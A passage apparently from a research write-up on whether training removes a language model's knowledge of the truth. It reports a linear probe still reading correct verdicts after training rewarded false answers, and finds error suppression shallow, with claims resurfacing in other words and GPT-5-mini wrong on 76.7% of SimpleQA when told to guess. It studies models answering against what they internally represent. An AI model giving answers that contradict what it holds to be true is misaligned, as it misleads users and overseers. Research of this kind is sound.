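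Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the right verdict from the model's internal activity. The same probe could still predict the right verdict after the model's honesty had collapsed, so the training had changed the model's answers without removing the information about the truth from its internal activity.

This is only indirect evidence about factual errors. A model can work out the answer to a logic puzzle from the question each time, but it has to store a birthday in its parameters, which training changes. The experiment also rewarded a false answer and found that the model retained the true one, whereas suppressing an error penalises a false answer and might leave it stored in the model. And a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use when it answers.

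The factuality fine-tuning experiments also used a classifier of the model's internal activity, but only to select training data, not to compare what the model represented before and after training.

Two results suggest that suppression can be shallow. The model that learned to avoid one sentence about Hsiao Yun-Hwa still made the same claim in other words. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of SimpleQA but was wrong on 76.7% of the questions when told to guess, so whatever taught it to decline had not stopped it from producing those errors.
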